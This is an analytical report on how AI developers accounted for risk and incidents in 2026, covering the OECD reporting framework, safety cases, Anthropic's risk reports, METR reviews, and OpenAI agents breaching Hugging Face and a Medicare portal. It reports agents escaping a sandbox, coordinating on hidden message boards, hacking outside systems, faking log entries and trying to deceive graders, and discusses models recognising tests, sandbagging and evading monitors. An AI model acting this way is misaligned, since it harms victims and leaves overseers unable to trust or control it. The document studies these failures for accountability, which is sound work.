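Businesses want both comparability and discretion, but these also conflict. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, 10 combined these with information about particular models, and one focused more on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. A firm choosing which of two shopping assistants to buy may find that one report describes a particular product and the other describes a corporate ethics committee.

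### General answers that nobody has checked

Bogen and colleagues read the reports, surveyed 110 people in the AI community and interviewed people involved with the framework. They found most answers in the reports "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described testing programmes but seldom gave error rates or other results, and most did not clearly distinguish current practices from plans.

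Some of this was due to the questionnaire, because many questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how. A company can truthfully say it has a policy on incidents without telling readers who can shut a system down outside working hours.

The large developers of general-purpose models had the resources to answer in detail, but some relied on documents they had written for other purposes and stayed vague about how their policies worked in practice. Others gave brief answers with links. Smaller organisations, with fewer documents to link to, tended to answer more directly. Bogen and colleagues suspect that intense public scrutiny may lead companies to manage their disclosures more tightly.

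Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon Web Services by the time it was published. The study supports the framework overall and recommends improving it. Its criticism of the answers is more credible because it goes against the donors' interests.

Bogen and colleagues want companies to disclose which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and with what result. Some participants use outside auditors or expert panels, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, so this disclosure would at least let readers tell which of their claims had been checked. Bogen and colleagues also propose asking companies who has the authority to make decisions in high-risk situations, which would bring the reports much closer to addressing controllability. They also suggest that companies update their reports after a major incident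 or a big jump in capability, because an annual report may otherwise describe a safeguard for months after it has failed.

### Two answers about stopping an order

Suppose two companies that make shopping assistants explain in their reports how people can keep control. Company A gives a general answer about its principles, while Company B gives details about its product that readers can check.

| Statement | Could an outsider check it? |
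|---|---|
| A: "We maintain robust human oversight throughout the AI lifecycle." | No, because nothing would clearly count as a breach |
| A: "We have procedures for suspending a system where appropriate." | Only that the procedures exist, if A shows them |
| A: "We are strengthening our shutdown capabilities." | No, unless A says what it will change and by when |
| B: "Version 3 cannot place an order above €200 without the customer's approval." | Partly by trying it, and fully by inspecting the software that controls payments |
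| B: "In 40 drills in March, operators stopped all new orders within ten seconds 38 times." | Yes, if B provides the logs or lets someone repeat the drills |
| B: "The two failures happened while a payment was in progress, and we have not fixed this." | Yes, with access to the logs and a test system |

Both reports would pass the OECD's checks. B's is far more useful, although A sounds safer on a quick reading because it admits no failures. A customer who reads B's report learns to be careful with payments in progress, and an expert can ask why B released the assistant with a known fault.

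B could also have invented its 40 drills. Its specific claim is easier to disprove than A's, but someone would still need the access and motivation to try. B therefore takes a larger risk, since a false number could get it delisted, while it is hard to imagine anyone proving that A's oversight is not "robust". A voluntary framework without verification gives a cautious legal department a reason to write vaguely, as A does.

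### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework in Paris on 28 May 2026 and demonstrated it on 2 June. OECD (2026) describes it as simpler, more structured and aimed particularly at small and medium-sized companies. Under version 1, 18 of the first 24 participants had at least 250 employees.

The seven sections remain, but some of the questions have changed. Organisations now choose from set answers for part of the form and write their own text for the rest. The form distinguishes between model developers, application developers and companies that deploy AI, so each can focus on the questions that apply to it. It also covers agentic AI, which acts with some independence, and lets organisations refer to tools in an OECD catalogue.

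These changes address several complaints about version 1. Set answers are quicker to complete and easier to compare, and small companies no longer have to puzzle over questions meant for firms that train their own models. Distinguishing the roles should also make it easier to see, after something goes wrong, whether the model's developer or the firm that deployed it was supposed to provide a safeguard.

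Tick-box answers are easy to count, but they do not make a report more reliable. If 40 companies tick a box saying they test their shutdown procedures, some may run monthly drills while others have tested them only once. The evidence still has to come from the written answers, which the Secretariat does not verify.

More than 50 organisations pledged to report under the new version, including Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as the Paris transport operator RATP and the online retailer Zalando. Anthropic and Google, which had both reported under version 1, were not on the list the OECD published at launch, though they could still report without pledging. The OECD accepts reports at any time and set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next analysis. Because the sample includes many more small companies and deployers, a change in the overall results since 2025 may reflect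 who reported rather than a change in developers' behaviour.

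## How a risk report argues that remaining risk is acceptable

Reports under the Hiroshima Process mostly describe how a company manages risk in general, but in a risk report the developer has to argue that the remaining risk from particular models is acceptable. This argument usually takes the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

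*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why developing or deploying their most advanced systems does not pose an unacceptable risk.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. The developer divides this into sub-claims that together would make the top claim true, and supports each with evidence, such as test results or an inspection of the software. The developer also states the assumptions it relies on but has not fully shown to be true, and lists the findings that would defeat the argument.

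This structure lets critics identify exactly which assumption they dispute. For example, a critic might accept the test results but doubt that the tests resemble real use. A developer that has said in advance what would defeat its argument will also find it harder to explain such a condition away when it occurs.

The danger is that the developer already knows which conclusion it wants. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case largely as paperwork.

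### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose the company behind the shopping assistant also uses an AI agent to write the assistant's payment software. The agent might exceed its instructions, for instance by deleting the €200 spending limit because the limit makes a software test fail. The company wants to claim that the agent is unlikely to cause serious harm by acting outside its instructions over the next six months, during which it will complete 100,000 tasks. The company defines serious harm as a loss above €1 million or a leak of customers' payment data.

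It offers three sub-claims:

- **The agent rarely attempts anything that could cause serious harm.** It made no such attempt in 30,000 test tasks. By the rule of three, the true rate is probably at most 1 in 10,000, or 10 attempts in 100,000 tasks.
- **Access restrictions stop most attempts.** Staff tried a range of forbidden actions from the agent's account, and the restrictions blocked 90% of them. That leaves one attempt.
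- **Monitoring catches most of the rest in time.** Staff planted harmful changes, and the monitoring system flagged 95% before they took effect. That leaves 0.05 harmful events.

The whole calculation is 100,000 × 0.0001 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.05. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%.

The argument depends on the agent behaving in real work as it does in tests, and on its attempts resembling the ones staff made. It also depends on monitoring finding an action that gets past the restrictions no harder to catch than any other, and on nobody running the agent outside the monitored system. The table shows how much the result changes when part of the argument fails.

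| What goes wrong | Expected harmful events in six months | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 5% |
| The restrictions block nothing | 0.5 | 39% |
| The monitoring catches nothing | 1 | 63% |
| The agent makes attempts in 1 of 100 real tasks, despite its clean tests | 5 | 99% |

If one safeguard fails, the other still limits the damage. But if the agent recognises tests and behaves better in them, the 30,000 clean results are weak evidence of how often it makes attempts in real work, and the estimate has no useful upper limit. The other two sub-claims also become weaker, because an agent that hides its behaviour may act in ways that staff did not think to try. The argument therefore depends most on the assumption that the agent behaves the same when nobody is testing it, and a developer can only partly support that assumption.

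The company should withdraw its claim if attempts are more frequent in real use than the tests suggested, if someone finds the agent running without monitoring, or if the company replaces the underlying model. Even if none of this happens, the company has to defend running a 5% risk of losing its customers' payment data.

### Anthropic's August 2026 report

In October 2025, Anthropic published its first argument of this kind, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), as practice for obligations it expected to take on later. In February 2026, version 3 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required regular risk reports and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate.

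The August 2026 report covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), these included two unreleased successors to Mythos 5. Anthropic's staff heavily used the more capable one, Model 2, to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. Model 2 was thus a much more powerful version of the coding agent described above.

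Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves others to separate policies, so a risk report would not cover a delivery of forty unwanted laptops, even if it happened often.

One threat covered in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) might use its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with them or with the organisation's decisions. The report divides its argument about this threat into eight claims, which distinguish pervasive misalignment from misalignment that appears only in some contexts.

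| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. The models have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the skill to act undetected | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| 3. The models have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from severe misalignment that it has missed and that depends on context | Low |
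| 5. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from unknown, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the right threats | Sufficiently |
| 8. Risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned | Low |

Anthropic is less confident in its safeguards under claim 6 than under claim 5. If a model were misaligned in everything it did, the safeguards would be only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. The argument about that danger therefore depends heavily on claim 3, that no such misalignment exists.

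Anthropic gives four reasons for claim 3. Its experience with earlier models suggests that hidden pervasive misalignment is unlikely. Its experience with training processes that it designed adversarially suggests that such misalignment is somewhat unlikely, as does its examination of how it trained the models in question. Its alignment assessment, a study of the models themselves, suggests that it is unlikely. Anthropic concludes that the four reasons together make it "very unlikely", though none of them alone supports more than "unlikely".

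Combining weaker evidence in this way is legitimate if the pieces are independent. If two independent checks would each miss a misaligned model one time in five, both would miss it one time in 25. But if both checks relied on tests that the model could recognise, they would tend to fail together, and the chance that both miss it could stay close to one in five. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones probably share some of this weakness, because behavioural tests are important to both.

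### The gaps that Anthropic reports

Anthropic lists four limitations of its argument about misalignment. The models may be better at covert action than it believes. Their abilities and inclinations may change suddenly as models grow. They may recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks. And some context-dependent misalignment may be more harmful and harder to find than it expects.

Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks models may understand how it monitors them better than its researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic, but its methods of measuring whether a model has recognised a test are imperfect. So Anthropic openly doubts the same kind of assumption that the coding agent's safety case relied on most.

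The company also disclosed its own mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through several, including a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. That would have been a defeating condition for the small safety case above. Anthropic had also let its training process grade models' written reasoning. Staff read that reasoning for signs of trouble, but a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to make it look harmless.

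The most serious lapse involved a different threat, help with biological weapons. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that an internal setting had disabled the safeguards and the logging on platforms where contractors gave feedback on models. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and affected 133 million conversations with about 50,000 contractors. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clear malicious use.

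When Anthropic published its February 2026 report, the lapse was continuing and the company had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. A reader could have checked every step of the report's argument without noticing the problem, because the relevant step was missing. Anthropic now rightly considers it more likely that there are other problems it doesn't know about. The omission is also a reason to put less trust in a brief claim like the seventh, that the company has considered the right threats.

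The public version of the August report has redactions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked it to judge how honest the report was. In its review, which Anthropic published, Mythos 5 wrote that the report was mostly candid but that one section was more reassuring than the full record justified. It also criticised the fact that the most informative incident had been left out entirely.

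Anthropic accepted these criticisms as fair. A model is an odd reviewer for a report on whether it can be trusted, and its praise would have been worth very little. Its criticism is more useful because publishing it was against Anthropic's interests. But readers still don't know what happened in the most informative incident, only that it is missing from the report.

### From "very low" to "low"

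In the 2025 pilot, Bowman and colleagues rated the risk that misaligned actions would substantially contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In August, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment to "low".

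SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, in which its models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic also thought that the evidence might still support "very low". The new rating therefore seems to reflect caution at least as much as a measured increase in danger. That caution is reasonable, because a developer should trust its earlier estimates less after its models do something it did not expect.

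The change is informative because the same company rated the same kind of threat and reached a worse result. But readers can't tell from the words alone how much worse, or which rating Anthropic would find unacceptable. The 2025 pilot explained "very low" partly by denying that the models posed a "significant" risk, which replaces one judgement with another. The 5% in the coding agent's safety case also depends on shaky assumptions, but a critic can at least recalculate it.

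Comparisons over time also require definitions to stay the same, and Anthropic changed two thresholds between the reports, one for biological weapons and one for automated AI research. iXBT's article describes the biological weapons change as a relaxation. The earlier threshold covered models that significantly help attackers, while the new one covers only models that functionally replace scarce human expertise. If a company changes a definition, it should give the rating under both versions at least once, so that readers can tell whether a better rating reflects a safer model or a looser threshold.

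The rating for automated research is confusing because accounts of it differ. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists it as unchanged at "low", though with less conviction, because the models scored so well on Anthropic's best tests that the tests could no longer measure improvement. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes the February claim about the same threat as "very low".

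### Models that only the developer uses

Model 2 had no customers who could report problems with it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If a company writes a safety report only at release, the report comes too late to address risks during that period.

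The guide is meant to help companies write one kind of report that satisfies California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and to argue in the report that this use is safe. The report can usually focus on the most capable or most dangerous internal model.

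They organise the risk by three risk factors and two threat vectors, or routes to harm. Harm requires all three factors and at least one vector. They propose indicators for each of the six combinations of factor and vector. A developer would mainly send the indicators for one vector, insider threats, to regulators in confidence, since publishing them could help the insiders.

When the risk depends on all the factors being present at once, a developer can reduce it by removing any one of them. But if one weakness makes several factors more likely together, the separate indicators understate the combined risk, as the multiplication in the coding agent's safety case can.

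Regular indicators would make internal use easier to follow than a single rating such as "low". A company could report the share of the coding agent's tasks that were monitored, the number of forbidden actions the agent attempted per 10,000 tasks, and how long staff took to respond to an alert. If monitoring coverage fell from 99% to 80% between two reports, readers would have reason to ask why, even if the overall rating stayed the same.

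OpenAI covers internal use more narrowly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, with respect to risks that arise when oversight is circumvented. Under that wording, an internal agent that disabled its monitoring could fall under the framework, while one that caused serious damage without evading monitoring might not. Outsiders also need to know which internal models count as "some cases", since OpenAI may be the only one that can tell.

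### What METR found in its reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the 2025 pilot, when it saw redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with the rating. It compared two versions of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised another review if the published changes affected its opinion.

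METR disagreed more strongly about automated research. Anthropic had argued in February that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report did not adequately support this. METR updated its review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make, but its conclusion stayed the same. It published both versions in May, with an appendix on the differences. The risk may still have been very low, but readers have to take that on trust if the argument for it is inadequate.

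In November 2026, METR reviewed the same topic in the August report with much better access, including a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic's measure is a doubling of the pace of progress from before AI sped it up. Anthropic had judged that this had not happened yet, though with less confidence than before.

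A separate METR study shows why this is hard to settle. METR estimates, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes most, though probably not all, of the acceleration to AI. A threshold of two is in the middle of that range, so "plausible" seems about right. Risk can also be low after an early-warning threshold is crossed, since the warning should come before the danger. But METR says Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, so outsiders can't fully retrace why METR found the risk low.

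METR has also tested safeguards directly. One of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI agent. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring with modest effort, but would have been caught almost immediately if the monitoring had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concludes that current models would find the monitoring very hard to beat. This conclusion depends on models writing down their plans in a form that monitors can read, so training that grades their written reasoning is a problem for the whole safety case.

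In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did similar work at OpenAI. METR's *Updates* reports that the two found a number of new vulnerabilities in three weeks. Such tests can reveal a weakness that a company's own account omits because nobody there has noticed it.

### What a reviewer chosen by the developer can establish

A reviewer that sees the unredacted report can tell the public whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the redactions hide anything important. Preparing material for a reviewer can also lead a developer to examine its own records more closely. In August 2026, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found material that its own search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this material led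 to the discovery of a fourth incident, beyond the three already disclosed.

The reviewer still depends on what the developer provides. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. They could assess Anthropic's reasoning but had no separate data to check the facts against. A reviewer working the same way on the February report would not have learned about the lapse involving the contractor platforms, because Anthropic did not know about it either.

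Anthropic could also have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions. In response to Anthropic's feedback, METR made minor changes to wording, clarified some points and improved part of its methodology, but changed none of its conclusions. Even an unused veto affects what readers can infer, because they would not normally see a review that the company had blocked. For the November review, Anthropic could redact only information that was not public, and METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

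Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many METR staff would fail the independence rules for accountants.

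The ties are a weakness, but METR's record is better than this criticism suggests. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for the work, though companies provide access and free use of their models. METR has also twice published disagreements with Anthropic on automated research. Gyges is more convincing about authority, since METR can publish an unfavourable opinion but cannot make Anthropic correct a report or stop using a model.

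Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, has had the power to request outside reviews and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects. These powers give reviewers some protection from managers who would prefer friendlier ones, but the trust is still part of the company's governance. Anthropic has since promised to embed outside evaluators in the company.

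METR's broader work has had similar limits. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot assessment of how several companies use AI internally. The companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication, which METR considers an improvement, but it says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR also wants periodic assessments of this kind across the industry.

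A more independent reviewer would still lack a standard for acceptable risk. Two experts could check the coding agent's safety case, agree on every figure in it, and disagree about whether a 5% risk to customers' payment data is worth six months of faster programming. The company could then follow whichever expert it preferred. The customers would bear much of the loss, but might never learn that the company had consulted the experts.

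## How developers accounted for unauthorised AI actions in 2026

A risk report covers harm that might happen. Once an AI system has taken an unauthorised action, the developer owes a different kind of report, an incident account. It should explain what happened, whom the developer told and when, what caused the event, what the developer has changed and what consequences it has faced. Outsiders can check an incident account more easily than a risk report if the injured party has its own records, but the injured party must first notice the incident. A customer who receives forty laptops instead of four will notice, but an organisation may never find out that an agent has entered its computers.

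### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's live systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual safeguards, did the rest.

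Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to inform the public. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company reported that an autonomous AI system had reached some of its internal datasets and credentials. It had closed the flaws, informed law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, and it apologised for the disruption. It did not know whose agents had attacked it. To reconstruct the attack, it first tried commercial AI models, but they refused to analyse the attackers' commands, so it used an open model on its own machines.

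OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate strange activity on their internal network. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them from its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day, nine days after the attack began, that OpenAI's models were probably responsible. It told the public on 21 July.

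OpenAI disclosed the connection soon after discovering it and corrected itself in public. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the main model "pre-release", which suggested that it would become a product. A week later it explained that the model was a research prototype and added that the agents had also used four accounts on other services. An early report with a few errors is much more useful to a victim than a polished one months later.

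### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August. Its account of the weeks before the attack is the most useful part, because nobody outside the company could have discovered what happened then.

In late May an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that should have been isolated were exchanging notes. It also saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking the ExploitGym test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought down an internal service, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaws it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

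Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That seems fair, because although OpenAI could not have predicted each step of the attack, its staff decided to let the run continue in June and to restart testing in July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was. In August it was still reviewing the practices behind these responses, so its account describes the decisions more fully than the reasons for them.

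OpenAI also worded its admission in two ways on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". The difference may be accidental, but only "should" is an admission that the company fell short of what it ought to have done, which is what a court would ask about under a duty of care.

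### OpenAI's explanation and remedies

OpenAI attributes the attack partly to tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to try forbidden methods. Training had sometimes rewarded them for similar cheating. They also adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

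OpenAI calls this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The combination may have been unexpected, but OpenAI had already seen or chosen most of its parts. It had trained the main model to be persistent, agents had been improvising message boards since May, and it had the test results showing which tasks no model could solve.

The remedies are more convincing, partly because some of them were expensive. OpenAI shut down the research model and restricted access to its weights. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. When it resumed reinforcement learning, it required automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in such training or in testing.

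OpenAI also set a rule that, after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If this rule had covered the 27 June alert, the test would probably have stopped, because that alert was genuine. An outsider with access to the alert records could check whether staff follow the rule, which is rarely possible with a promise to strengthen monitoring.

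OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It already had monitors of this kind before July but had not applied them to these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitor using what it learned from investigating the incident, so catching the same incident again is an easier test than catching a new kind of misconduct.

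OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board review the remedies. Both can question management, but they belong to the organisation giving the account. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security consultancy IANS, points out that broader questions remain open about which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

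### What METR and Redwood Research added

METR and Redwood Research published a joint investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the same day as OpenAI's report. It reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The investigators, METR and Redwood, also disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI said in July that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, and its technical report still presented the attack that way. The investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves within hours of finding one another. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they worried that it would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating.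 OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

OpenAI's blog post also includes much of this explanation, so the two OpenAI texts differ in emphasis. The difference affects the remedy. If agents are trying to steal answers, a developer can guard the answers better. But if they are trying to deceive whoever is checking them, they may also deceive any additional checker, and the developer has to ask whether it can trust the records its own account is based on.

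METR and Redwood's independent account is more cautious than OpenAI's about log tampering. OpenAI reported that no tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR and Redwood found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which agents had faked some entries. All the fakes they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones they had missed.

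In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) notes that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. METR and Redwood partly filled this gap by reporting that each agent had instructions to use only one specified flaw and a warning that any other approach would fail the test. Unclear instructions are a poor excuse, since many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway.

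### The terms of the independent investigation

Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them much more data. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Their analysis used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

The version published by Redwood Research lists the seven questions the parties agreed on. The questions cover which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they collaborated and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The parties excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and the likely success of its remedies.

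The Decoder reports that METR had called for broader investigations that trace misbehaviour to its origins in training and judge whether the developer's planned countermeasures would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months and that a narrower investigation could supply basic facts sooner. The July investigation supplied such facts, but the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. The account of the missed warnings therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's word, though it is easier to believe because it embarrasses the company.

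OpenAI could also redact anything that was not public, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. METR stands by its findings, but admits that what it wrote and redacted was influenced by concern that the report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. An investigator with a legal right of entry would not have this concern, because its access would not depend on an invitation.

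The investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and they often accepted the attacking agents' view of events uncritically. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also could not have done the work in six days without it, which suggests that they needed more time.

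### The Medicare portal

The next case became public because OpenAI reviewed its records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages. On 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

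Japan's 2017 draft left closed spaces out of scope. Such an exemption would give OpenAI no argument about Medicare, where the agent had a task unrelated to hacking and could already reach public websites. It would give OpenAI only a weak argument about Hugging Face, because ExploitGym was meant to run in isolation but the space turned out not to be closed.

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. It still had not told Australia two weeks later, when it published its Hugging Face report, in which it promised clearer rules on who decides about notifying affected parties. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The email came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it.

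The agency noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived. It confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office was told on 19 September, and the Prime Minister revealed the breaches later that month. A security official at the agency planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The government therefore caused some of the delay in informing the public, but far less than OpenAI did.

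Hugging Face had detected the intruder itself, so OpenAI could not have kept that attack quiet for long. Services Australia, however, had noticed nothing. OpenAI deserves credit for searching its old records and reporting what it found, although it did so late. But when the victim is unaware, a voluntary system depends entirely on the developer to investigate and report, and outsiders cannot count the cases in which it did neither.

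### The hearing in Sydney

On 6 October an Australian parliamentary committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he began with an apology. Sam Altman, who runs the company, had declined to appear.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, as calling the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He accepted that this was wrong and that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered without OpenAI's email.

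OpenAI had followed that advice with Hugging Face in July, when it published preliminary findings a day after making the connection. Its facts were much less complete then than they were for Medicare in August. A more likely reason for the different treatment is that Hugging Face was already investigating and had told the public, though Kwon's explanation does not depend on that.

Of all the accounts OpenAI gave in 2026, this one came closest to accountability in Bovens's sense. OpenAI had not chosen the committee or agreed its questions, and the members could ask follow-up questions and gave their judgement in public. The hearing also revealed that OpenAI's agents had accessed data in at least five Australian federal and state government websites. The company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, though most of them are unlikely to get a parliamentary hearing of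 their own. It was reviewing tests going back to November 2025.

Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and said it would support mandatory reporting. The government set up a task force, began examining whether the breach had broken Australian law, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. On 23 November, at a senator's request, it released almost 100 pages of documents. The documents let outsiders compare OpenAI's account of the notice with the recipient's records, and also showed the government's own delays.

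### Anthropic's three breaches

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The earliest breach happened in April, at least 91 days before the public heard of it.

Anthropic's account was incomplete because it did not include a fourth incident, which came to light during preparations for METR's review. Preparing for this outside review improved the account before METR gave an opinion. The incidents also contributed to Anthropic's higher rating for misalignment risk in August.

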